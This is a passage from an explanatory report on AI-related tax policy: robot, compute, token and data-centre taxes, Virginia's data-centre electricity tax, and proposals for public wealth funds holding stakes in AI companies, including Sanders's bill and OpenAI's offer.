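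Korinek and Lockwood suggest building such a tax on the corporate income tax, which already applies to legal entities that aren't people. Its deductions for depreciation and interest would have to change, because they roughly exempt the normal return, which a harvesting tax is meant to reach. During the first stage, however, these deductions help keep investment going. A government would therefore have to judge when AI companies no longer invested mainly to serve human customers, and changing the deductions too early could seriously damage growth.

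## Should AI itself be taxed?

A government could tax the machines or their output directly, instead of waiting for somebody to earn or spend AI's profits. Several politicians proposed such taxes in 2026. Most economists who study taxation would rather tax consumption and economic rents, although some of their models support a small tax on robots.

### Four kinds of AI tax

| Tax on | Who pays | What it applies to | When |
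|---|---|---|---|
| Robots | The firm that owns or operates them | Their number, value or capabilities | On purchase or every year |
| Computing hardware | The owner of the chips, often a cloud company | The value of the chips or the calculations they perform | On purchase, every year or with use |
| Tokens | The AI provider, which adds the tax to the bill | The amount of text a model processes, or its price | Whenever somebody uses the model |
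| Data centres | The operator | Electricity, water or reserved power capacity | Usually every month |

A token is a piece of text, on average a little shorter than an English word. AI companies usually charge businesses by the token and consumers by the month.

Korinek and Lockwood classify a tax on robots or computing hardware as a tax on capital, and a tax on the tokens that households buy as a tax on consumption. A tax on the tokens that businesses buy falls on an input to production and has very different effects.

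### A hospital and a household

Suppose a government adds 10 per cent to the price of all AI services. A hospital uses AI for two office tasks, and a household subscribes to a chatbot.

| Use of AI | Price before tax | Price after tax | Alternative | Result | Tax collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital checks an insurance claim | $95 | $104.50 | Staff do it for $100 | Hospital switches to staff | $0 |
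| Hospital writes up patient notes | $60 | $66 | Staff do it for $100 | Hospital keeps the AI | $6 |
| Household pays for a month's subscription | $20 | $22 | Going without | Most households keep it | $2 |

The hospital now spends $100 to check a claim it could have checked for $95, and the government gets nothing. The tax on patient notes raises money, but patients and insurers will probably end up paying it. A $6 tax on the patient's bill would have raised the same amount and let the hospital use the cheapest method for both tasks. Some households will cancel their subscriptions, which is also a loss, but no business switches to a more expensive production method.

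In 1971 the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees proved a general version of this result, known as production efficiency. Under certain assumptions, a government should tax what people consume without distorting firms' choice of inputs. Korinek and Lockwood therefore recommend taxing AI services only when households buy them, at least while people still consume most of what the economy produces. Taxes on hardware become more useful in the second stage they describe, when AI systems keep much of the output.

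Taxes on inputs can build up along a supply chain. If a claims-processing company pays tax on its tokens and then sells a hospital a taxable AI service, the hospital pays tax on a price that already includes tax. VAT avoids this by letting most businesses deduct the VAT they have paid on their inputs. European hospitals usually can't, so they already pay VAT on AI services they buy but not on their own employees' wages.

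The argument assumes that the staff who no longer check claims will do other work worth $100. If they would otherwise be unemployed and value their free time at only $50, keeping them on costs society $50 while the AI costs $95, so the tax does some good. The argument also assumes that the government can redistribute income well enough by other means. The models that support a robot tax start by dropping this assumption.

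### When a small robot tax makes sense

Suppose robots lower the pay of factory workers and raise the pay of engineers. The government would like to compensate the factory workers, but it can see only how much people earn, not how much pay they have lost to robots. Redistributing through a steeper income tax discourages people from working. A robot tax slows automation and narrows the pay gap directly, so the government needs to redistribute less through the income tax. The robot tax is worthwhile as long as this benefit exceeds the output lost by using fewer robots.

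Three well-known studies find that the best tax is small or temporary:

- In *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022), Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles find that a government should tax robots while today's routine workers, who can no longer change occupation, are still working. Once they retire, the best rate is zero. Younger people can choose other careers, and a permanent tax would encourage some of them to train for jobs that robots can do.
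- In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (2023), Costinot and Werning use estimates of how robots affected American wages at different income levels. Their best rate is between 1 and 3.7 per cent of a robot's value.
- In *Optimal Taxation of Robots* (2023), Thuemmel finds a positive rate for the United States but only a small gain in welfare, which becomes negligible as robots get cheaper.

The best tax rate on robots can fall even while automation makes incomes more unequal. When firms use few robots, the tax reduces output only slightly. As robots spread, the same rate distorts much more of the economy, and its effect on relative wages may not grow as fast.

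These rates are a poor guide for AI because they depend on which workers the machines replace. Industrial robots mostly displaced low- and middle-wage factory workers. If AI mainly lowers the pay of lawyers and programmers, it could reduce wage inequality, and the same reasoning would favour subsidising it. Thuemmel's theory allows for a subsidy even for robots. However, wage inequality would not be the main concern if most of the savings went to shareholders, whom governments can tax more effectively through profits and capital gains than through a tax on AI.

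### The tax advantage machines already have

Before adding a tax on AI, a government could stop taxing labour more heavily than machines. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo estimated in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020) that the effective American tax rate on labour was between 25.5 and 33.5 per cent. For equipment and software, it was only about 5 per cent after the tax cuts of 2017. Very roughly, a worker keeps about $70 of every $100 an employer spends on her, while a machine's owner keeps about $95 of every $100 an employer spends on renting it. Firms may therefore automate a task even when a person could do it at a lower cost to society.

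In one economic model, moving to the best tax rates on labour and capital would raise employment by about 4 per cent. This would mainly mean lowering taxes on labour and raising them on capital. If the government can't do this, a special tax on automation becomes useful, but only for tasks that machines do barely better than people.

The American tax code has since become more favourable to machines, because the 2025 law lets companies deduct many investments immediately. In September 2026 Senate Democrats asked Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft how much the law had saved them on data centres (Almazora, 2026, *AI tax breaks draw Warren probe of Meta, Google, Amazon, Microsoft*). South Korea's "robot tax", often described as the world's first, was also a change to a tax break for investment in automation. Faivre and Cen cite research suggesting the change may have been a cost-effective way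 to create jobs.

Letting companies deduct the full cost of equipment immediately can amount to a subsidy when they also deduct the interest on money borrowed to buy it. Limiting the interest deduction and cutting taxes on low wages would narrow the gap between taxes on labour and equipment without penalising every computer purchase, although the government would have to replace the lost wage-tax revenue.

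### Steering what companies invent

Taxes could also influence which technologies companies develop. Suppose a software company can build either a tool that helps nurses care for more patients or one that replaces some nurses. The second tool would earn the company $1 million more, but it would shift $10 million from nurses to their employers. If the government moved that $10 million back to the nurses, and each dollar moved discouraged 20 cents' worth of work, society would lose $2 million. That is more than the company's extra $1 million, so society would do better with the first tool. A tax of slightly more than $1 million on the second tool would persuade the company to build the first.

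Korinek and Lockwood describe a 2025 paper in which Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz make this argument more generally. When redistribution is costly, a government should discourage technologies that replace workers and encourage those that make them more productive. But this policy stops working once AI has made most labour nearly worthless, because little valuable labour is left for technology to make more productive. Governments could still encourage technologies that make food, housing and other necessities cheaper.

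In practice, AI that helps workers is hard to distinguish from AI that replaces them. The same model can help one nurse write her notes and let a hospital dismiss another, and its developer may not know which use will be more common. Korinek and Lockwood suggest that taxes on computing or tokens could also steer innovation, but a flat tax would make both kinds of tool more expensive. It would slow the adoption of AI without doing much to favour the tools that help workers. Research grants or hospital purchasing rules could distinguish between the two more precisely.

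### Proposals in Congress

In May 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren called for a tax on the energy that AI data centres use (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Warren for TIME*, 2026). Larger data centres would pay more (Fox Business, *Elizabeth Warren calls for taxing AI industry to 'invest in people'*), and she is open to more radical taxes later. Other progressives have proposed taxing tokens (Roll Call, *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes*, 2026). In August Senator Ron Wyden proposed an excise tax on data centres and wanted to exclude them from some existing tax breaks (Becker, *Wyden proposes new taxes on data centers*, 2026).

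Faivre and Cen give three reasons for taxing AI: to discourage harm, to share its gains and costs, and to pay for oversight. They also argue that a tax has a political advantage, because Congress can pass many tax measures by a simple majority, while other bills usually need 60 votes in the Senate.

An electricity tax can address the first reason if data centres raise their neighbours' bills or strain the grid. A tax on the electricity used encourages companies to save power, while a tax on reserved capacity encourages them to forecast their needs accurately. Ohio regulators tackled inaccurate forecasts without a tax by requiring large data centres to pay, for up to 12 years, for at least 85 per cent of the capacity they reserve, even if they use less.

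Paying for AI oversight would take very little tax revenue. Faivre and Cen report that Congress gave the federal standards agency NIST at least $55 million for AI research in the 2026 fiscal year. Virginia's new tax on data centres could raise about 11 times that amount.

### What Virginia passed

Virginia has the world's largest concentration of data centres and appears to be the first American state to tax their electricity. The Virginia General Assembly's *Data center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026) charges 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour from July 2026 to July 2028. It covers power that operators generate themselves, so they can't avoid the tax by building their own gas turbines. It does not distinguish AI from other computing, so a data centre that stores bank records pays the same rate as one that runs chatbots. This avoids difficult questions, such as whether electricity used for web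 searches counts as AI use if the results later help train a model.

The state can keep at most $600 million a year and must refund the rest to the operators, minus administrative costs, in proportion to what they paid. At 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, revenue reaches the cap when data centres use about 55 billion kilowatt-hours a year. If they used twice as much, the refunds would cut the effective rate to about 0.55 cents. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Virginia legislature approves tax on data center electricity consumption* therefore describes the tax as a way to balance the budget rather than a "sin tax" like those on cigarettes. The tax also applies to renewable power, which would make little sense if the tax were meant to reduce pollution.

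Virginia's data center energy consumption tax had raised $91.4 million by the end of October, according to *Virginia runs $394 million ahead of revenue forecast through October* (Schmidt, 2026). To meet its forecast of $600 million by the end of June, the state needs about $64 million a month, slightly less than the $66.5 million it collected in October. But October may not be typical, because some of that money may have been late payments for the summer. *Spanberger's new data center energy consumption tax nets $25 million* (Kutner, 2026) reports that the first collection brought in only $25 million, although it was supposed to cover two months.

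Virginia still exempts data centres from sales tax on their equipment. The exemption cost an estimated $1.6 billion last fiscal year, according to Kiplinger's *Virginia Approves First-of-Its-Kind Data Center Power Consumption Tax* (2026). Some state senators wanted to reduce or end it, and the electricity tax was the compromise. The Uptime Institute, an industry body, warns against comparing the estimate too directly with the electricity tax's revenue, because the estimate relies on what companies report, includes local taxes and varies with construction. Even so, the tax would raise more than the exemption costs only if the true cost were much lower than the estimate.

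Production efficiency is a reason to exempt business equipment from sales tax, and also a reason not to tax the electricity that powers it. Virginia now subsidises data centres relative to businesses that pay sales tax on their equipment, but also taxes data centres' electricity. A simpler policy would treat all businesses' equipment alike and charge data centres for any costs they impose on the grid.

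Yancey (2026) warns in *Taxes from data center electricity helps lower health insurance rates* that the revenue could give Virginia a financial interest in having more data centres built. The cap limits this incentive, because further construction brings in no extra revenue from the tax once it has raised $600 million. That sum is also only about 2 per cent of the state's general revenue, judging by collections so far this year. The incentive would grow if lawmakers raised the cap and came to rely on the money for health care.

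### Counting tokens

*Position* sets out the most detailed plan for a token tax. The AI company would add a percentage to the customer's bill and pay it to the government of the country where the customer is. Small providers would be exempt, as would businesses that use AI to produce something else. Cloud companies would check how many tokens each provider had processed. If they couldn't verify the number, officials would charge a standard amount for that type of model or, as a last resort, inspect the model's internal workings. Neither the token checks nor the standard charges work reliably yet, so for now the plan depends on inspections that companies would probably resist.

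If the tax is a percentage of the bill, the tax office needs only the provider's sales records, as it does for VAT. Token counts matter if the government charges a fixed amount per token or if a company bundles AI with other products at a single price. Counting them is difficult because models divide text into tokens differently, the same sentence can use more tokens in one language than in another, and many models produce long passages of hidden reasoning before they answer.

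A fixed charge per token would take a larger share of sales revenue as prices fall. If the price of a million tokens dropped from $10 to $1 and customers bought five times as many, revenue would halve while the tax bill rose fivefold.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens sold | 100 million | 500 million |
| Sales before tax | $1,000 | $500 |
| Revenue from a tax of 10% | $100 | $50 |
| Revenue from a tax of $1 per million tokens | $100 | $500 |
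| Fixed charge as a share of the price | 10% | 100% |

The percentage tax raises less money even though people use much more AI. The fixed charge would raise more, but it would double the price of the cheaper model, so customers would probably not buy five times as many tokens. *Position* argues that tokens are a steadier tax base than computing, because a more efficient model can produce the same 1,000 tokens with half the calculations. This is true of a fixed charge per token, but under the percentage tax that the paper proposes, revenue would fall if the provider passed its savings on to customers.

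### Private models and relocation

A company that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers buys no tokens. *Position* suggests that governments could tax such companies by keeping an international register of advanced chips and monitoring how companies use them. This would require a lot of surveillance for a tax that exempts most business use. If the company sells a chatbot to the public, the government can tax those sales whichever model the chatbot uses. Privately run models would become a serious problem only if the government extended the tax to AI that businesses use themselves, because large firms could avoid it more easily than small ones.

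Moving abroad would not help a provider avoid a tax based on where its customers live, and many countries already collect VAT on foreign digital services this way. A special tax on AI could still provoke threats of American tariffs, as digital services taxes have. Taxes on hardware and electricity are easier to escape, because a company can build its next data centre elsewhere. Virginia's tax may have little effect on such decisions for now, because a data centre that takes two years to build would open after the tax expires, unless lawmakers extend it.

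The tax is also small compared with what an AI data centre might earn. One that draws a gigawatt around the clock would owe about $96 million a year, which is about 1 per cent of its revenue if it brings in $10 billion a year.

### How much money could it raise?

A token tax that applied only to households would raise little at first. If Americans spent $50 billion a year on AI subscriptions, a 10 per cent tax would bring in at most $5 billion, or about 0.1 per cent of federal revenue. Including $500 billion of business spending would raise the total to as much as $55 billion, but it would create the same problem as in the hospital example. Taxing businesses would also reduce their taxable profits, which would offset some of the added revenue.

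A tax on businesses' use of AI would have to be very heavy to replace the revenue lost when workers are displaced. The European translator who cost 50,000 euros a year lost her job to a foreign AI service that cost 20,000, and her government lost 13,830 euros in tax. To recover all of that, a tax on the service would have to add about 20,600 euros to its price, because it would also reduce the firm's profit and therefore the tax the firm pays on that profit. The service would then cost 40,600 euros, which is still less than the translator, so the firm would still replace her.

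If competition cut the price of the service to 5,000 euros, the tax needed would fall to about 13,300 euros but rise to 265 per cent of the price. Firms would then have a strong reason to run an open-weight model themselves. The version of the tax in *Position* would collect nothing from the translator's old employer, because it exempts business use, where AI replaces most workers. A token tax that tries to make up for lost wage taxes will therefore affect which technology businesses choose.

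## Could a public fund own part of the AI industry?

A government that owned shares in AI companies would receive part of their profits without raising the price of AI. Norway already does this through its sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund with shares in more than 7,100 companies, according to Boursorama's *26 milliards d'euros envolés* (2026). In 2026 a left-wing senator, President Trump and the AI company OpenAI all suggested that the American public should own part of the companies that build AI, with stakes ranging from 5 to 50 per cent.

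### How Norway's fund works

A sovereign wealth fund needs a source of money, a mandate defining what it may buy, a rule for how much the government can spend from it, and somebody to run it.

| | Norway's arrangement |
|---|---|
| Source of money | The state's income from oil and gas |
| Mandate | Invest only abroad, with about 70% in shares and most of the rest in bonds |
| Largest stake | 10% of the voting shares in any listed company |
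| Spending rule | Over time, only the expected return after inflation, currently put at 3% a year |
| Governance | Parliament and the finance ministry set the rules, and the central bank manages the investments |

Norway's oil fund held 22,014 billion kroner on 30 September 2026, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026), or about $2.3 trillion, according to Jornal Económico's *Noruega* (2026). Three per cent of that is 660 billion kroner a year, or roughly 118,000 kroner for each of Norway's 5.6 million people. The government spends the money through its ordinary budget rather than sending cheques to citizens.

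The spending rule protects the budget from swings in the fund's value. Between July and September, the fund's value fell by 670 billion kroner, more than a normal year's spending from it. Its investments lost only 0.5 per cent, so much of the fall probably came from a stronger krone. Under the 3 per cent rule, a drop of that size lowers the yearly allowance by only about 20 billion kroner.

Norway could build its fund because it taxes oil companies' profits at 78 per cent and for decades did not need all the revenue. The American government runs a large deficit, so to own shares in AI companies it would have to take them, persuade the companies to donate them or borrow the money to buy them.

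### A 20 per cent stake and a 20 per cent tax

Owning a fifth of a company resembles taxing a fifth of its profit, but the money arrives at different times. Suppose an AI company pays out only a fifth of its profit as dividends and reinvests the rest. (The table ignores all other taxes.)

| | 20% tax on profit | 20% public stake |
|---|---|---|
| Good year: $10bn profit | $2bn in cash | $0.4bn in cash, plus a claim on $1.6bn of reinvested profit |
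| Bad year: $5bn loss | Nothing, and up to $1bn less tax in later years if the company deducts the loss | Nothing, and shares worth perhaps $1bn less |
| Another company buys it for $200bn | Nothing from the sale, but the new owner keeps paying the tax | $40bn, but no share of later profits |

The tax brings in cash sooner, but the stake has the advantage when a company reports little taxable profit. If the company deducts the cost of new data centres immediately or books its profits in Ireland, it owes less tax, but the public still owns a fifth of the data centres and the Irish profits. A stake can also gain value years before a company makes any profit, because investors pay for the profits they expect.

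A public stake also has weaknesses. Managers can waste reinvested profit on bad projects, and founders can move valuable parts of the business into companies they own themselves. If the company sells new shares to other investors, the public's percentage shrinks unless the government buys some too. The government therefore has to monitor a company more closely as a shareholder than it would to tax the company, which only requires checking the accounts.

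### Shares as insurance

Shares in AI companies would tend to pay most when AI replaces workers and revenue from wage taxes falls, so a government could hold them as insurance. Suppose a country collects $100 billion a year in wage taxes. It also owns AI shares worth $500 billion and spends 4 per cent of their value each year, or $20 billion. The table shows four ways its finances might develop.

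| What AI does | Wage taxes | Value of shares | Spending from the fund | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disappoints investors | $110bn | $200bn | $8bn | $118bn |
| Makes workers more productive | $120bn | $750bn | $30bn | $150bn |
| Replaces workers, and AI companies keep the gains | $60bn | $1,500bn | $60bn | $120bn |
| Replaces workers, and competition makes AI cheap | $60bn | $250bn | $10bn | $70bn |

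If AI falls short of expectations, the fund loses most of its value, but the government can afford the loss because people still have jobs and pay tax. If AI companies take over much of the work and keep the gains, the fund makes up for the lost wage taxes.

A public fund's stake in AI companies fails as insurance when AI replaces workers but competition keeps the price of AI low. The savings then go to the businesses that use AI and to their customers. A fund that also owned part of those businesses would recover some of the money, and consumption taxes would collect some of the rest.

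If many investors buy AI shares as insurance against losing their jobs, the shares become expensive and earn less on average. A government might still accept a lower return in exchange for money that arrives when it needs it most.

A public fund would be especially useful to countries that import their AI. These countries usually can't tax a foreign AI company's profits, but they can buy its shares on the stock market. Buying shares requires no new treaty and would not provoke a tariff. American law also exempts foreign governments from tax on most dividends from American shares. But a poor country that already struggles to borrow could not buy many shares.

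### Half of every AI company

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the US Senate on 18 June 2026. It would impose a one-time tax of 50 per cent on AI companies, payable in shares. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the fund. Each existing owner would keep the same number of shares but own half as much of the company.

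The tax would apply to companies once they had more than $200 million a year in revenue from AI data centres, AI chips and other computing equipment, advanced robots or large AI models. A model counts as large if its training took at least 10²⁵ calculations, a threshold that officials would adjust as training methods improved.

A company with other lines of business would have 90 days to separate them from its AI business. After that, the AI company could not own, finance or share directors with any other kind of business. Google, for example, would have to separate its AI models from its search engine, which now uses them to answer searches.

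A seven-member commission would run the fund. The president would choose the members from lists drawn up by Senate and House leaders, and the Senate would have to confirm them. At most four could come from one party. The commission would vote the fund's shares and place directors on the companies' boards. Its goals would be worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Other shareholders could not sue the directors for putting these goals ahead of profit.

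Sanders's summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay every American more than $1,000 a year. An annual payout of 5 per cent would match that figure, since it would come to $350 billion, or about $1,020 for each of some 342 million people. That $350 billion is about 7 per cent of what the federal government collects in a year. The bill would also let Congress spend the money on health care, education and housing, which would leave less for direct payments.

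Finding $350 billion in cash would be harder. Many technology companies pay small dividends or none, and the bill bars payouts that would require the fund to sell shares. If the companies paid out 0.5 per cent of their value in dividends, the fund would receive $35 billion, or about $100 per person. To pay $1,000 each, the commission would probably have to use its votes to make the companies pay much larger dividends, which would leave them less to invest.

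Munis (2026) reports in *'Make AI work for ordinary people'* that OpenAI and Anthropic were unprofitable when Sanders introduced the bill. Sanders replied that the public couldn't lose money on shares it got for free. That is true of the original shares, but people who had come to rely on the payments could still lose that income. If AI shares fell by 60 per cent, the yearly payment would drop from $1,020 to about $410. Capital gains tax revenue would probably fall at the same time, as it could in California.

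### What OpenAI offered

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" in April 2026. It would pool shares donated by AI companies and distribute the returns to citizens, according to The Next Web (2026). OraCore's *OpenAI's public wealth fund pitch could reshape AI gains* adds that the fund could own companies that use AI. This would partly protect the fund if AI became cheap.

In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5 per cent stake in the company. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Sam Altman Floats Plan to Give US Govt 5% OpenAI Stake* describes the plan as a national fund modelled on Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted every leading American AI developer to contribute 5 per cent. The talks were at a very early stage, according to Axios' *OpenAI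 courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), and Altman told Sanders that he could not support a 50 per cent stake.

At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, 5 per cent of the company was worth about $42.6 billion. If the government paid out 5 per cent of that sum each year in equal shares, every American would get about $6 a year. Adding 5 per cent of Anthropic, at its May valuation of $965 billion, would raise the payment to about $13.

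Such a small stake would provide very little insurance. Dynan and colleagues project that federal revenue after 30 years would be about 2 per cent of GDP lower if AI's gains go to capital than if they go to high earners in general. That is roughly $640 billion a year in today's economy. If both companies tripled in value, a 5 per cent stake in each would provide about $14 billion a year. Sanders's fund would provide just over $1 trillion if it tripled in value and could convert that much of its stock into cash.

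Anthropic's position is less clear. Sanders counts the company as a supporter because it suggested national funds with stakes in AI. But Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reported in June that Anthropic was staying out of the plan to donate shares. Axios notes that a later Anthropic paper favoured investment accounts for individuals, with priority for people whose jobs are exposed to AI.

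### What Trump has said and done

Trump said in June that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. Zuckerman (2026) recounts in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that he promised "the public will become very rich". The White House has not said how large a stake it wants or how it would use its shareholder votes. Munis reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, prefers a sovereign wealth fund, while the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, would rather put the shares into individuals' savings accounts.

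In February 2025, Trump ordered officials to plan a national fund, but they have made little progress, according to *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (Schena, 2026). Government agencies have instead made 30 investments, worth $27 billion in total, in companies such as U.S. Steel and the chipmaker Intel. Intel's shares rose by nearly 400 per cent in the year after the government took its 9.9 per cent stake, but the whole chip industry was booming, so the rise is weak evidence that officials choose investments well. No law reserves the income from these stakes for displaced workers or any other purpose.

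As of early December 2026, Congress does not appear to have voted on Sanders's bill, which had no co-sponsors when he introduced it, and no AI company appears to have given the government any shares.

### Shares in return for public help

Liam Byrne, a Labour MP who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, wants Britain to bargain for a stake in the companies it helps. *A Piece of the Machine* (Byrne, 2026) proposes a National AI Dividend Fund that would receive part of the gains when public money, infrastructure or data helps a company make a profit. The fund would grow out of the government's Sovereign AI fund, which has £500 million, or about £7 per person.

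Britain can bargain with electricity connections because they are scarce. Byrne reports that another 315 data-centre projects had applied to join the grid by July, and that Microsoft had been offered connection dates as late as 2033. Suppose an earlier connection would make a data centre worth £200 million more. The government could offer one in return for shares worth £50 million, and the company would still be £150 million better off. Because the company can refuse, such a deal discourages investment much less than a forced transfer would.

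Bargaining for shares might lead officials to favour the companies that offer the most over the projects that would do the most good. If the fund holds shares in a British subsidiary that owns only a data centre, the subsidiary earns whatever its American parent pays to use the centre, so the parent can keep the subsidiary's profit low. The fund would do better with shares in the parent company, but Britain may not have enough bargaining power to get them. The New Statesman argues that Britain has too few AI companies of its own even to begin the American debate about public stakes.

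Other British proposals involve different exchanges. LabourList (2026) published a plan to build a fund from the value of public data. Lib Dem Voice's *A Liberal answer to artificial intelligence* suggests that companies contribute shares in return for access to national computing facilities, or that regulators require the largest AI developers to contribute them. In October, a parliamentary committee urged the government to take stakes in the technology companies it funds (Woollacott, 2026, *UK government urged to take stakes in publicly-funded tech firms*).

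### What the public thinks

In a June 2026 survey that Schena cites, about seven in ten Americans said the government should require AI companies to transfer half their stock to a sovereign wealth fund. But support for an idea often falls once people hear the case against it. Californians, for example, rejected a 5% wealth tax on billionaires after an expensive campaign against it.

British polling shows why the idea appeals to people. In a May survey by King's College London, which Byrne cites, 65 per cent of the public expected AI's economic benefits to go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, and only 7 per cent expected society to share them fairly. The survey shows that people distrust how the gains are likely to be divided, but it doesn't show that they would prefer a public fund to higher taxes.

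### Could Congress take the shares?

Opponents would almost certainly challenge Sanders's tax in court. The American constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax, other than an income tax, among the states by population. If a tax on shares counted as direct, a state with few AI investors would have to pay as much per person as California, which would make the tax unworkable.

The bill calls the levy an excise tax on AI activity and avoids the word "property". Excise taxes only have to follow the same rules throughout the country, and in 1911 the Supreme Court upheld one on doing business as a corporation. Opponents could argue that taking half of a company is a tax on property, whatever the bill calls it. They could also argue that it is a seizure of property, for which the constitution requires fair compensation. Courts rarely treat taxes as seizures, but this tax would also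 give the government half the votes, so earlier cases are an uncertain guide. The Hoover Institution calls the proposal's legal feasibility uncertain.

A donation would avoid most of these problems, although Axios reports that even OpenAI's offer would probably need an act of Congress. The government took its Intel stake under a law that subsidises chipmakers, and no similar law covers AI developers.

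### The effect on investment

Sanders argues that the public deserves a share because AI companies trained their models on humanity's books, songs, code and conversations. The Hoover Institution objects that AI, unlike oil, isn't a natural resource and depends on continued innovation by private companies. Both points have some force, because chatbots required human knowledge as well as enormous investment in computers and research.

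Sanders's tax could discourage new investment because it would apply to new companies and new shares as well as existing ones. Whenever an AI company issued shares to investors or employees, it would have to give the fund an equal number. A one-time tax would not have this effect if investors had not expected it and knew it would never be repeated, because it would fall only on investments they had already made.

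Suppose an AI company is worth $100 billion after the initial tax, so the fund and private investors each own $50 billion of its shares. The company then sells new shares for $10 billion and builds a data centre worth exactly $10 billion.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the company | $100bn | $110bn |
| The fund's half | $50bn | $55bn |
| New investors | – | $10bn |
| Earlier private investors | $50bn | $45bn |

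The fund gains $5 billion without contributing anything, and the earlier private investors lose $5 billion. Those investors would break even only if the data centre were worth $20 billion, twice what it cost. The company could avoid the problem by borrowing the money, but a young, unprofitable company may struggle to borrow enough.

The revenue threshold would also lead some founders to stop growing their companies or move abroad before reaching it. A start-up with $199 million in AI revenue would owe nothing, but with $201 million it would lose half its shares. The bill tries to stop existing companies from leaving by treating many of them as American even after they move, but it can't stop founders from starting new companies abroad.

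The fund could avoid much of the damage by paying for half of any new shares. It would then put $5 billion into the data centre and own $5 billion more of the company, and the earlier investors would lose nothing. This would work much like a cash-flow tax, with the government sharing the costs as well as the gains.

### Owning the companies you regulate

A government that owns AI shares loses money whenever a safety rule makes AI companies less profitable. If regulators delayed a dangerous model and OpenAI's value fell by 10 per cent, or about $85 billion, a government with a 5 per cent stake would lose about $4 billion, and one with a 50 per cent stake would lose about $43 billion. If a rule lowered the value of the whole industry by 10 per cent, Sanders's fund would lose $700 billion and everyone's yearly payment would fall by about $100, which would give millions of voters a reason to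 oppose the rule.

OpenAI's offer became public days after the US government had delayed one of its models, as Tom's Hardware reports in *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. One investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the offer looked like an attempt to win favour with the administration. Zuckerman suspects that a fund could mainly protect AI companies from regulation and competition. A friendlier regulator might be worth more to OpenAI than the $42.6 billion in shares it would give up.

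Governments already face a version of this conflict. A government that taxes profits at 21 per cent loses revenue when a rule makes companies less profitable, but it still regulates banks and drug companies. A 5 per cent stake adds only moderately to the government's financial interest in profits, while a 50 per cent stake adds much more. Even a 5 per cent stake, though, is more visible than a tax and may come with personal contacts between executives and officials.

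Public ownership could also make AI safer. Directors appointed by the public would hear about dangerous plans earlier than regulators do, and with half the votes they could block those plans. Sanders considers this one of the main reasons for his bill. The benefit depends on directors who understand the technology and are willing to give up some of the fund's income. A regulator with the power to inspect AI companies could get much of the same information without owning shares.

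The government would face a similar conflict over prices. Suppose competition between AI companies lowers their profits by $100 billion a year and saves their customers the same amount. The public loses $50 billion as the owner of half the industry but gains up to $100 billion as its customers. People are better off overall, but the fund's accounts show only the loss. Sanders's bill forbids the commission from coordinating competing companies, but the government could still protect the value of its shares by, for example, restricting foreign or open-weight models.

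### Keeping politicians at a distance

The Hoover Institution describes a similar American debate in the 1930s over Social Security, the public pension system. The original plan was to build up a large reserve, and officials disagreed about whether to invest it in private companies. Business groups and the Republican senator Arthur Vandenberg feared that such investments would give Washington too much power over the economy. Congress allowed the system to hold only government bonds, and within four years Congress had largely given up on the reserve. A future Congress could just as easily spend an AI fund during a recession or a war.

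Canada has a way to limit this danger. Its public pension fund, which manages more than C$700 billion, keeps its assets separate from the government's budget. An independent process selects the fund's directors for their professional expertise, and politicians can change the rules only with broad agreement between the national government and the provinces. Even Norway's fund, which holds only small stakes, faces regular political disputes about which companies to exclude.

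Sanders's commission would have much less protection. It would belong to the Treasury, and politicians would choose its members. The president could dismiss members only for reasons such as neglect of duty, but the Supreme Court has recently weakened similar limits. The commission's goals could also conflict. If an AI company could raise its profits by replacing a million office workers, the commission would have to choose between protecting their jobs and increasing everyone's payment, and the bill doesn't set a priority.

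### Four ways to get the shares

| Method | What the public pays | Likely size | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced transfer | Nothing at first | Up to half the industry | Court challenges and less investment |
| Donated shares | Nothing openly | About 5% | Companies may expect favours |
| Buying AI shares on the market | The full price | Whatever the government is willing to borrow | Heavy losses if AI shares fall |
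| Buying a broad index fund | The full price | Whatever the government is willing to borrow | Smaller gain if a few AI companies keep most of the profit |

Buying shares on the market avoids legal disputes and has little effect on the companies, but a government that borrows to do it is gambling. Suppose it borrows $100 billion at 4.5 per cent and pays nothing back for ten years. It then owes $155 billion. If the shares have grown by 8 per cent a year, they are worth $216 billion and the government gains $61 billion. If they have tripled, it gains $145 billion, but if they have halved, it loses $105 billion. The timing could matter a great deal, since Anthropic's valuation more than doubled between February and May. Buying a little each year would reduce the risk of paying the highest price.

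When companies hand over shares directly, the government doesn't need to value the shares, which is an advantage over a wealth tax. But Sanders's fund would have to value them every year to calculate its 5 per cent payout. The payout on half of Anthropic would have been $9.5 billion at the February valuation and $24 billion at the May one, although the company might not have had any more cash to distribute.

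A broad index fund, which buys a small part of every large listed company, would still have a lot invested in AI. Zuckerman notes that seven technology companies with large AI investments make up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The fund would also own shares in banks, hospital chains and manufacturers, some of which would profit if AI became cheap. With small stakes in thousands of companies, the government would have less reason to protect any one of them from regulation.

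For most governments, an index fund with rules like Norway's looks like the best of the four. It provides weaker insurance than a fund that owns only AI companies, but a government can start buying before anyone knows which companies will win. The fund would have to be large to matter. A $1 trillion fund that spent 3 per cent a year would give the United States $30 billion a year, less than 1 per cent of what the federal government now collects in tax.

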